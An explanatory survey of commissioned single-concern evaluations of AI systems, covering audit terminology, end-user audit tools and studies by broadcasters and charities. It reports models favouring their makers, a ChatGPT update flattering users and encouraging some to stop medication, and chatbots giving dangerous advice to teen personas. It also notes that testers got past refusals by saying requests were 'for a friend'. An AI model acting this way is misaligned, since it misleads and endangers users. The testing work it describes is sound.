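# Commissioned tests of AI systems on a single concern

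## What it means to commission a test of one concern

A commissioned test of an AI system on a single concern is a test that someone outside the company behind the system requests to find out whether the system does one particular thing. Suppose a consumer association suspects that an online retailer's AI shopping assistant steers people towards the retailer's own products. Members have written in about it, and staff have seen it happen once or twice, but these cases don't show whether the assistant is biased or the retailer's products were simply the best choices. So the association asks a university laboratory to put a large number of shopping questions to the assistant under controlled conditions and report whether it favours the retailer's goods more often than it should. A test like this, which answers one stated question about one kind of behaviour, is a targeted evaluation.

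The association's suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The trade publication PPC Land reported that Amazon's own brand, Amazon Basics, made up only 0.6% of the products recommended by Amazon's assistant Rufus in one sample. This low figure doesn't rule out favoritism, because we don't know how often Amazon Basics deserved the recommendation. If the brand made up 0.1% of the suitable products, Rufus would have recommended it six times as often as its share justified.

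In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models discuss their makers' scandals too favourably. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable each response was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. They argue that nobody could detect such a bias through normal use, because it only shows up in statistics over many responses. This is the main reason to commission a test rather than just try a model out.

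### The basic terms

The *model* is the trained network that produces the text. The *system* is the product built around it, including the company's instructions to the model, filters, memory of earlier conversations, and tools such as a catalogue search. Shoppers use the system, and a bias could come from any part of it.

It is easy to confuse testing a model with testing a shopping assistant built on it. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* gave three of Anthropic's Claude models the same 20 products and short instruction, 50 times each. Asked for coffee beans, two of the models favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times out of 50. The test deliberately left out the private instructions that a company adds when it builds a shopping agent, so the result applies to the models and not to any shop's assistant.

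Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured a similar gap. They sent 117 real product questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through the consumer websites and, a fraction of a second later, through the APIs, the connections that software developers use. For ChatGPT, the website and API answers to the same question shared on average only 12.0% of the web domains displayed as sources. For Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. The researchers could not determine the cause, because the underlying models may also have differed. Whatever the cause, a consumer association should test the version its members use.

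A *scenario* is one test case, consisting of a situation and the messages that the evaluator sends to the system. For example, a shopper with €40 to spend might describe two kettles and ask which to buy. A *transcript* is the full record of one scenario as it ran, and the *test battery* is the full set of scenarios. Because there can be thousands of transcripts, evaluators often use a *judge model*, an AI model that reads and scores them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did this after checking the model's labels against labels that human annotators had agreed on. An *evaluation* is any structured test of a model or system. An *audit*, as used below, is a check against an existing rule, standard or claim.

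### Who does what

The *requester* names the concern and asks for the test. The *evaluator* designs and runs it, and the *developer* is the company that makes the AI model being tested. Someone also has to pay for the test, and the association's members, a regulator, or perhaps the developer's own engineers have to read the result and act on it. In the example, the association is both requester and payer, the laboratory is the evaluator, and the retailer is the developer because it trained its own model. If a retailer licenses its model from another firm, the request should name both firms, since either could have introduced the lean.

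The same person or organisation often holds several roles. Finke and Casper set their own question and ran their own test, as did the Search Engine Journal writer. A company can also request a test of its own product, pay for it and control what is published. When the requester is also the evaluator, they may build the test around the answer they expect. When the developer pays, evaluators who hope for more work from it may soften their findings, as Bogen (2025) points out in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation.

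### What a complete request contains

A laboratory can't test the claim "Your assistant is biased" until the request specifies seven things. The association might fill them in as follows. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Part of the request | What the association writes |
|---|---|
| System and version | The assistant in the retailer's phone app, as a new customer in one country sees it, during two named weeks. The evaluator records the app version and any model name on display. |
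| Concern | When two products suit a shopper about equally well, the assistant picks the retailer's own because of whose it is. |
| Kinds of use covered | A shopper pastes in two listings for household goods and asks which to buy. Open requests ("find me a kettle"), repeat orders and voice use fall outside the test. |
| Measure | The share of transcripts in which the assistant picks the item under the retailer's brand name. Each pair of listings runs twice, with the brand names exchanged. Two assistants whose makers sell no household goods get the same pairs. |
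| Threshold for alarm | The retailer's assistant picks the retailer's name at least 10 percentage points more often than either of the other two assistants does. |
| Budget | €30,000 and ten weeks, for 150 pairs, both ways round, five runs each, on three assistants: 4,500 transcripts. |
| Terms of publication | The association publishes whatever the result. The retailer sees the report two weeks early and may correct errors of fact, with no veto. |

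If brand names make no difference, swapping them doesn't change the odds that the assistant recommends each kettle, so across the two versions it recommends the one with the retailer's name half the time on average. Anything above half is the effect of the name. A name can also attract recommendations because the brand has earned a good reputation, so the test includes the other two assistants.

The concern needs careful wording because favouritism can enter when the assistant searches the catalogue, when it questions the shopper, or when it makes the final pick. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a study with synthetic shopping agents and no real consumers, examines the second case. The platform asks about an attribute on which its preferred product excels, the shopper answers truthfully, and the recommender follows the answer to a product that the shopper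 would have liked less. This can happen without anyone boosting the product in the ranking. Paid placement raises a different concern. According to City News Service's *In an Age of AI Shopping Assistants, Conventional Wisdom Prevails*, brands pay platforms to feature their products. Favouring an advertiser's kettle is different from favouring the retailer's own. The request in the table covers only the final pick between two pasted listings, so a clean result would leave the search and the questions untested.

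Sometimes the requester cannot name a version. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the ChatGPT website did not show logged-out users which model had answered them. In such cases, the requester has to specify fixed dates instead. Bogen advises evaluators to define the threshold before the test. Otherwise the result is less likely to lead to action, and the people in charge can explain away a bad figure. Finke and Casper went further and publicly registered their plan in advance.

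### What it is not

A general benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators run on many models to compare them. The retailer's assistant could score highest on a benchmark of shopping skill and still favour the house brand whenever products are closely matched, because the benchmark wasn't designed to test for that bias.

In open-ended red-teaming, testers attack a system to see what goes wrong, and identify a concern only at the end. OpenAI, for example, told the red-teamers of its GPT-4o model to explore its capabilities and look for novel risks. Such testers might discover that the shopping assistant invents discounts, a problem no one at the association had thought of, but they would not learn how often it does so. Bogen wants each kind of work to inform the other, since a narrow test can only find problems that somebody thought to test for.

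A complaint or incident report records that something happened to someone, but not how often it happens. Fifty complaints could come from a hundred conversations or from ten million. Surveys record people's opinions of assistants. In a Shanghai Consumer Council survey with 4,308 responses, reported by City News Service, 85% of respondents had tried AI product selection and only 16% believed that the recommendations accurately matched their needs, but users could have the same opinions of a perfectly impartial assistant.

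A compliance audit starts from a rule. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, forbids large "gatekeeper" companies from ranking their own products more favourably than a third party's. To apply it, an auditor would first have to settle whether the retailer is a gatekeeper and whether a chatbot's answer counts as a ranking. The association can skip both questions because it is asking what the assistant does, not whether that is legal. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, makes a related distinction between checking a company's own claims and testing against criteria independent of them. Claims are easier to check with a yes or no, and consumer law already offers remedies for false ones. So if the retailer advertises its assistant as impartial, the association may want to quote the advertisement in its request.

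Then there is the shopper's own casual trial. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* suggests asking the assistant for its ranking rules, and rephrasing a request to see whether the answer changes. The trouble with the second idea is that answers change anyway. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent ChatGPT the identical question hours apart, two answers had on average only about 18% of their combined products in common. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because one phone under two names counted as two products.)

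Asking the assistant to explain itself is worse. Digital Trends' *Amazon and Walmart’s AI can spot fake ‘Made in USA’ labels* describes a study in which a Columbia Law School centre tested two retailers' assistants. Both could spot listings whose "Made in USA" claim contradicted the stated country of origin, which is a good thing to test. The researchers also asked why the companies did not act on such listings, and Walmart's assistant answered that its silence was a business calculation. That answer is text from a language model, and nothing in the account suggests that the model had access to Walmart's deliberations.

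### Hard cases

A developer sometimes pays for a test of a concern that it chose itself. The hiring-software company HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA to examine its video-interview assessments, then required people to accept a legal agreement before seeing the results. Bogen considers the approach of its competitor pymetrics better. Academics examined pymetrics's system under a published contract and budget, and the company paid their university before seeing the results and had no right to edit the findings. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for conflicts of interest. Both tests were targeted evaluations, since they checked the company's own claims about bias, but they fall outside the practice described here because no outsider had named the concern. Who pays does not matter. If rejected job applicants had posed the question, the test would have qualified even if pymetrics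 had paid for it. The same applies to an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

A charity that tests without permission clearly meets the definition. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits non-profits, journalists and academics with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems, but notes that such work does not conventionally count as auditing. The charity has less access, since it can usually only send inputs and read outputs. Bogen warns that a system can pass a statistical test for bias on its outputs while relying on unacceptable stereotypes to produce them.

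A regulator commissions a test of one concern when it picks out a system and asks a new question about it, but some of the reviews regulators require are audits. After a dispute over discriminatory housing advertisements, the US Department of Justice required Meta to engage an outside reviewer for its ad-delivery system. Meta could propose the reviewer, and the government could accept the choice or go to court for a different one. This resembled a commissioned test because one agency had a concern about one system. But the reviewer's job was to verify quarterly reports against metrics from the settlement, so by that stage the work was a compliance audit. New York City's Local Law 144 is purely an audit requirement, because it obliges companies to commission a prescribed bias measurement of automated hiring tools whether or not anyone suspects a given tool.

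A user who types ten prompts is usually running a casual trial, and because answers vary so much between repeats, ten prompts can settle very little. One person can still run an evaluation, though. The Search Engine Journal writer used a fixed list of products, a fixed instruction and 50 fresh runs per model, which is enough structure to count as one. An ordinary user can meet that standard by choosing the question and the measure before starting and keeping every transcript, including the uninteresting ones. Software for end-user audits, which are examinations led by the people who use a system or are affected by it, can help with the record-keeping.

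### Audit, evaluation, assessment

People in this field do not agree on terminology. Bogen found that *auditing*, *impact assessment*, *red-teaming*, *evaluation* and *assurance* are often used interchangeably. In a later talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, she warned that lawmakers can require an "audit" and get one without any gain in safety, because they had a different activity in mind. Her example was Local Law 144, whose fixed metric works well for comparing companies but poorly for finding new forms of discrimination.

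Researchers who define their terms define them differently. For Raji and colleagues, an audit compares a product's behaviour with stated expectations. They add that "third party" is ambiguous too, since some people apply it to a consultant paid by the company and others would not call that consultant external. *Audit Cards* (2025) reserves *audit* for a formal process that an organisation carries out, and calls the test within that process the evaluation. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers *assurance* as the wider term, on the grounds that *audit* sounds punitive and backward-looking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing so strictly that, under its definition, no one yet audits the most advanced AI developers.

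The practice varies as much as the vocabulary. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents named no explicit auditor role, and over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

From here on, *evaluation* means any structured test, whoever runs it. *Audit* means only a check against an existing rule, standard or claim, except in the phrase *end-user audit*, and *assessment* appears only in *embedded assessment* and in names. The term *targeted evaluation* has some precedent. Bogen sorts inquiries from "exploratory" through "structured" and "focused" to "specific", and notes that focused work is sometimes called targeted evaluation. Her focused category also includes interviews and studies of how an organisation works, whereas a targeted evaluation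 always involves running the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call their study an audit, but it counts as an evaluation here because they compared chatbots with one another and with themselves, and did not check them against a rule.

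## How ordinary users raise and test a concern

The consumer association in the example had €30,000 and a university laboratory, but a single shopper with the same suspicion may have only a phone and a free evening. To get from the suspicion to a result, somebody has to put it into words, write scenarios, run them often enough to count, judge the transcripts and persuade someone to act. Researchers and non-profits have built tools that do parts of this work for people who can't program. The tools differ mostly in which parts they leave to the user.

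### Stretching one person's judgment

Publishers such as The New York Times used Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic an online comment is, to label comments, reject them or pass them to a human. A reader whose comments keep disappearing may suspect bias, but she only sees what happens to her own. To test her suspicion with a count, she would have to judge hundreds of comments, which few people will do. With IndieLabel, a research prototype from 2022, the user judges about 20 and the software predicts the rest of her judgments. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried it on Perspective in *End-User Audits*.

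Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, explains the steps. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and non-toxic, where a small difference of opinion changes the outcome. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel then trains a model that predicts how this user would rate a much larger set of comments. Twenty ratings are enough because Perspective's training data included each annotator's individual ratings, so IndieLabel can base its predictions on the annotators whose ratings resemble the user's. Film recommendations often rely on the same technique, called collaborative filtering.

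Next, the user picks a topic from a menu or creates one by typing a list of words. IndieLabel charts the comments on that topic, showing where Perspective's score and the user's predicted rating agree or differ. The user reads the comments where they differ, selects some as evidence, adds notes on why Perspective got them wrong, and sends these to the developer as a report. An end-user audit covering several topics took about half an hour.

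The 17 participants, none of them technical, found problems that experts had already documented and some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and it flagged slurs that the communities concerned had reclaimed. It also too often flagged discussion of sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault. Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when a commenter used it to insult someone, while others objected to any use.

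IndieLabel can't settle that dispute, because it measures how far a system departs from one person's view. The tool partly predicts that view, so some apparent disagreements will be its own mistakes about what the user thinks. The user therefore needs to read the comments before reporting them. Seventeen people can uncover a problem, but they can't show how many others would see it the same way.

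The method also needs a system that scores every item, and existing ratings from individual people. Michelle Lam, who led the work, told Stanford HAI that it could be applied to social media feeds or the rating of job applicants. It is harder to apply to a shopping assistant, which writes a new answer each time and so has no list of scored items to compare with the shopper's opinions.

### Noticing a harm and describing it

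WeAudit (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later prototype, deals with systems that generate images. The researchers started by watching 11 members of the public, aged 18 to 80, look for bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Ten had never used such a system. The participants could often sense that something was wrong, but all struggled to say which part of an image was harmful and why. One compared images of "Rich People" and "Poor People", saw that the poor people all dressed the same way, and didn't know how to describe the problem. Examples helped people get started, but some then tried little else.

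The researchers also interviewed seven people who develop generative AI products in industry. These developers wanted reports to spell out what the user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom. They had no correct answers to check the reports against, and they knew that an unusual complaint might be noise or might come from a minority that everyone else had overlooked.

The resulting workflow has two loops. In the investigation loop, a user tries prompts, inspects the images, reflects on them in light of personal experience and writes a report. In the deliberation loop, other people discuss the report and check whether they can see the harm too, which may lead someone to try new prompts. The software shows the results of two prompts side by side, keeps a history and offers 50 worked examples. It also shows which groups and harms other users have neglected. On the report form, users describe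 what the images would look like if someone fixed the problem, because the answer often reveals what they objected to.

Deng and colleagues had 45 students at a US university use WeAudit on Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes, then left the discussion forum open for three weeks. The students filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. A student from Pakistan thought the images for "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were much better quality. This comparison is a rough flip test, like the association's brand-name swap. Each prompt produced only a handful of images, so the difference could be chance, but it is worth testing in an evaluation.

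The students also focused on race and gender, which accounted for 76 and 65 of the 205 tags naming an affected group. Students who opened more worked examples reported more harms per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but those who read the most examples often submitted close variations on what they had just read. No comparison group worked without the tool, so the study can't show how much of the success was due to WeAudit rather than to having 45 students look for bias for 40 minutes.

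The researchers recruited 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of those who read a report understood why its writer found the images harmful. For a few reports, most of the checkers did not understand, although everyone on the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that the writers of these reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. A developer that discarded every report that failed a majority vote would lose the ones it most needed outsiders to write.

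Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the results, and all found the reports useful for understanding and reducing harms. Several would decide what to fix first by how surprised other users were, and one explained that this surprise predicts how people will react if someone posts the image on Twitter. Deng and colleagues object that this protects the company's reputation more than the people in the pictures. The practitioners were also reading tests of somebody else's product and imagining how they would use such tests at work. So the study shows that developers can understand these reports, but not that they would fix anything because of them.

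### Writing a test without programming

A WeAudit report still needs someone to turn it into a proper test. Weval, a working platform from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, is meant to let people write the test themselves. The organisation's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* illustrates this with an imaginary doctor in Mumbai. A well-nourished patient has joint pain, fatigue and slight hair loss, and the doctor's chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections from poor sanitation instead of the more likely autoimmune conditions. The doctor could use Weval for free to describe such cases and the criteria for a good answer, and the platform would run them on the most popular language models.

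According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, Weval's existing tests include prompt templates, validation procedures and a rubric (a written list of what an answer should and shouldn't do). The platform combines contributions into composite leaderboards. A combined score can hide the result of a single test, so a requester with one concern should look at the result for that test. A stored test can run again when new models come out. For 2026, the organisation planned a suite of tests on truthfulness and impartiality with continuously updated leaderboards.

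Several groups used Weval in 2025, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* recounts:

- Before Sri Lanka's local elections, civil-society groups tested models on practical questions that voters might ask. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied local context.
- In India, the organisation SimPPL tested advice on reproductive and maternal health in three languages, with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed.
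- Mental health professionals helped to write a test on suicidality, child safety and psychotic symptoms.
- About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the United States discussed what political bias in AI means. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70% agreement across the political groups.

These tests examine concerns from outside the AI companies, and they go well beyond a laboratory demonstration. The evidence of their effect is weaker. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that evaluations on Weval influenced how AI companies tuned and released models, but this is its own account and it doesn't name a model that changed. Weval has shown that people can write tests without programming, but most of the contributors were professionals or organised groups, so it hasn't shown that anyone can.

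The models that Weval runs also differ from the products that people use. The organisation's other imaginary user is a teacher in rural Montana whose school district requires him to use a disappointing AI assistant. Weval could show him how popular models plan a lesson for a rural class, but not how his district's assistant does. The shopper has the same problem if the retailer's assistant runs only inside the retailer's app.

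### From many reports to one concern

People who use these tools already suspect a problem. Some problems are hard to suspect from a single experience and become visible only when many people describe theirs in one place. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent channel for collecting these accounts. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts when certain patterns appear. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

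Their main precedent is VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. A single report isn't proof, so officials look for a side effect that people report more often than expected after a particular vaccine, and then investigate it. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the VAERS reports indicated that the extra risk was among younger men, which narrowed a general worry to a question that researchers could study.

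Some people complain more readily than others, which makes reports hard to interpret. In an invented example, one ethnic group makes up 30% of a bank's loan applicants but 45% of those who report unfair treatment by its loan algorithm. The bank may be treating the group worse, or its members may simply be more likely to report. If they were 1.3 times as likely to report as everyone else, about 36% of reports would come from the group even under equal treatment, so 45% would call for another explanation. A method that some of the same researchers developed for such cases assumes a limit on how much reporting rates can differ, then rechecks the totals as reports arrive while controlling the risk of a false alarm. The results depend heavily on the assumed limit, which the reports alone can't confirm.

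For the shopping assistant, such a channel might show that complaints about the house brand mostly involve kitchen appliances and began after a particular app update. The consumer association would then know which products and which version to test first.

Reports need to be analysed together as well as collected. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a response, but according to Dai and colleagues it doesn't analyse the complaints as a whole. Academics who did so found worrying trends. Social media sometimes brings reports together by accident, but a bug that produces funny screenshots has a better chance of attention there than one that quietly harms a few people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after about a week because so many users had posted examples of the chatbot flattering them and even encouraging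 people to stop taking medication. Reddit threads from around the same time, about users who developed "spiritual delusions", brought no comparable response. That problem was harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that its presentation on Reddit as a series of personal stories also mattered.

A related approach is to choose the measure first and then collect data from volunteers. Mozilla used its browser extension RegretsReporter to collect examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. Statistics from Fairfare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, contributed to legislation.

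Aggregated individual reporting for AI systems was still a proposal in June 2025, when Dai and colleagues knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use. They concede that people might manipulate the reports or never hear about the reporting system, and that a company running its own system could withhold what it learned.

### What people already do on their own

Many people test models without any special tool. They try a few prompts from their own work, compare the answers and choose the model that feels better. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this habit, commonly known as vibe-testing, in *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of the 51 people they surveyed, 82% had done it, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at whether the answer fitted their way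 of working. The respondents volunteered through social media, and only about three of them (6%) were non-technical, so the survey describes how enthusiasts test models and reveals little about other users.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and YouTube. From these and the survey, they concluded that people personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer. They built a prototype to do both automatically. It turns a short description of a user into a profile, rewrites standard coding problems to suit that person, and has judge models choose between two models' answers from that person's point of view.

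In one comparison, the judges chose between answers from GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on behalf of a beginner. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time with the original problems and 77% with the rewritten ones. Neutral rewording raised its win rate only to 6%, so the change didn't come from rephrasing alone. By default, GPT-5.1 often gave short solutions while the smaller model explained things like a tutor, and telling GPT-5.1 more about the user largely removed that disadvantage.

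The size of the effect is uncertain. The judge models agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on the original problems, but the human check on the rewritten ones was small and inconclusive. The main experiments also used four fictional users written by the researchers.

For someone with a concern, the two-part description may be more useful than the prototype. People usually vibe-test to find out which model suits them, whereas the shopper wants to know how often one assistant does one thing. In both cases the result depends on the wording of the request and the standard for judging the answer. Unless the shopper sets both before testing, nobody can tell whether the test has found a bias or just a different preference in kettles.

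### The burden on the people affected

A serious objection to much of this is that if the people an AI system harms also have to find the harm, document it and argue for a fix, the company gets free quality control from those it has treated worst. Deng and colleagues call the hidden part of this work "invisible labor". Their students tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they filed. Some tried many more and reported little, but practitioners found many of those few reports especially valuable. Paying per report would underpay these people, but one practitioner worried that paying for exploration would attract others who only pretended to explore. People who look for degrading images of their own community also have to see the ones they find.

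The researchers chose students partly to avoid placing this burden on marginalised communities at an early stage. This was considerate, but it means the evidence comes from people who may have had less at stake.

They argue that companies should pay for work they benefit from. Paying people on a large scale is possible. In India, the Collective Intelligence Project and its partners paid workers to help test models in 11 languages, with more than 25,000 questions and 100,000 manual evaluations. But people paid to answer questions don't necessarily choose them, and the developer still decides what to fix.

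In the community-led alternative, affected people organise the testing and use the results as they see fit. Deng and colleagues point to Turkopticon, where workers on Amazon's piecework site Mechanical Turk review the people who hire them, and to Dynamo, which helped the same workforce campaign together. Neither needs the company's cooperation. Drivers have similarly used pay figures from Fairfare to organise. Lam suggests that outside platforms could host end-user audits when a developer refuses to help, although users would then have to rely on public pressure to get changes made.

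This gives communities more control but doesn't reduce the work, and money is a constant problem. Dai and colleagues note that many outside projects depend on foundation grants and disappear, as the once-praised browser extension UberCheats did. A commissioned test could split the work more fairly. Affected people would name the concern and decide what counts as harm, since nobody else can do that as well, and a paid evaluator would run the 4,500 transcripts.

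### Naming a concern and waiting for the answer

An ordinary user would find it simplest to type a question such as "Does this shopping assistant favour its own brand?" and come back later for a result. None of the tools described so far works this way. IndieLabel and WeAudit are research prototypes in which users look for problems themselves, and Weval requires someone who knows the subject to supply scenarios and criteria.

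Two other tools come fairly close to letting a user just name a concern. *MicroEvals*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a user's prompt on several models at once. Its public collection holds more than 2,500 of these small tests, but the user has to think of a prompt that would expose the problem. Simon Willison, a software developer, released smevals in July 2026. Its user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to read the instructions and build a set of tests. This takes little more than naming a concern, provided the user already has a coding agent and is comfortable with command-line software.

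A service that handles the whole process may exist. Software can increasingly write the scenarios automatically, but the service would also need access to the product the user is worried about, a sensible measure, enough runs to rule out chance and someone to pay for them. The surest route for most people is still to take the concern to an organisation that already has the money and staff to test it.

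## Single-issue tests by charities, broadcasters, buyers and regulators

Organisations with the money and staff to test AI systems for a single concern have mostly tested the public product, as any customer could. Broadcasters have checked how assistants handle the news, charities have posed as teenagers in distress, and the Dutch privacy regulator has asked chatbots for voting advice. Each organisation chose its own concern and ran its own test without needing the developer's help, although uninvited testers can run into legal trouble.

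### How assistants handle the news

In February 2025, the BBC reported significant problems in over half of the answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. It then joined the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, in a larger test to find out whether the problems extended beyond the BBC. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports the results, which cover 22 organisations, 18 countries and 14 languages.

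The 30 core questions came from audiences' real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The organisers picked stories that many of the broadcasters had covered and didn't try to trick the assistants. Each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, starting a new chat each time. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who marked the answers. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that the source didn't have. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

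Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, often because the cited page didn't support the claim or there was no cited page. The 45% figure overstates how often assistants get the news wrong, since only 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The overall rate also depended on the mix of questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

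The questions resembled real use, but each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how assistants handled their own journalism. Few people add such an instruction, and it may have affected the sourcing scores by pushing assistants towards one outlet. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to their articles than usual.

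The test also had no human comparison. The organisers could have mixed in short, unlabelled explainers written by journalists and had them marked in the same way. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that all news organisations occasionally make such errors, and without that comparison nobody can say how much worse the assistants are. The markers also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for an audience. To guard against exaggeration, teams at each broadcaster rechecked every significant problem the journalists recorded.

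In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Some of this improvement may come from the questions. The organisers had to settle them further in advance to coordinate 22 organisations, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants. But the second round used only free versions of the assistants, which may have made the results worse. The fall is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much the developers improved their products.

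The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that Reuters asked the companies for comment. The broadcasters also gave developers a toolkit that classifies the errors, including over-confident tone and false claims about whether a source is available. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research body, presented a replication with similar results in January 2026. But the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the answers were more than a year old. Before the report came out, OpenAI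 had already replaced the default ChatGPT model used in the test. The study was credible because journalists marked every answer, but this also made it slow and expensive to repeat.

### Posing as teenagers

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaigning non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), tested whether ChatGPT would give vulnerable teenagers dangerous advice. Researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds. One persona was depressed, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third was interested in alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each, then held recorded conversations of up to two hours, improvising when ChatGPT suggested something further. If it refused, they often got an answer by claiming the request was for a friend or a presentation.

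These three conversations showed that the product could give harmful advice to a user registered as a 13-year-old, but they were too few to establish how often. So the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API and labelled the 1,200 responses by hand. They judged 638 of them (53%) harmful.

The 53% figure became the headline, but it came from responses through the API, without the accounts, registered ages or product settings of the app teenagers use. It therefore describes the model rather than ChatGPT as a 13-year-old finds it. The prompts also asked for harmful material and drew partly on self-harm forums, which is reasonable when testing a safeguard but means that 53% is not the share of teenagers' conversations that produce harmful responses. CCDH didn't run the same conversations from adult accounts, so the study can't show whether registering as a child made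 any difference.

PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT handles such conversations. KIRO 7's *Tech Talk* describes how a Seattle radio newsroom tried some of the requests. ChatGPT gave detailed explanations about alcohol along with warnings, but refused to draft a suicide letter and offered a crisis line instead. The results confirmed some of CCDH's claims and also showed how much conversations can vary.

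After OpenAI released GPT-5, CCDH ran a follow-up with a better comparison, sending the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. It counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*). Using the same prompts on both models is the right way to test whether an update helped, but a gap of 11 answers could well be chance. The result is therefore better evidence against a large improvement than evidence that GPT-5 was worse.

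OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on OpenAI's own tests, where higher scores are better. The score for handling requests for self-harm instructions rose from 0.805 to 0.890, and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. These results are compatible with CCDH's, because CCDH compared GPT-5 with a different model and used its own prompts and definition of harm. To find out whether the October changes fixed the problems CCDH found, someone would have to run CCDH's prompts on the October version.

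CCDH's next study, with the broadcaster CNN, compared ten chatbots. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Half the scenarios were set in the United States and half in Ireland. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The comparison helps check a claim developers sometimes make, that a request is too ambiguous for any chatbot to recognise as dangerous, because if one chatbot usually recognises it, the others can probably do better.

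### Testing a safeguard before and after its launch

The most recent study of this kind tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 as a default mode for under-18s with parental alerts, a study mode and less "friend"-like behaviour. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, ran the test through its Youth AI Safety Institute, which the OpenAI Foundation partly funds. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, some sent before the launch and some after, and rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

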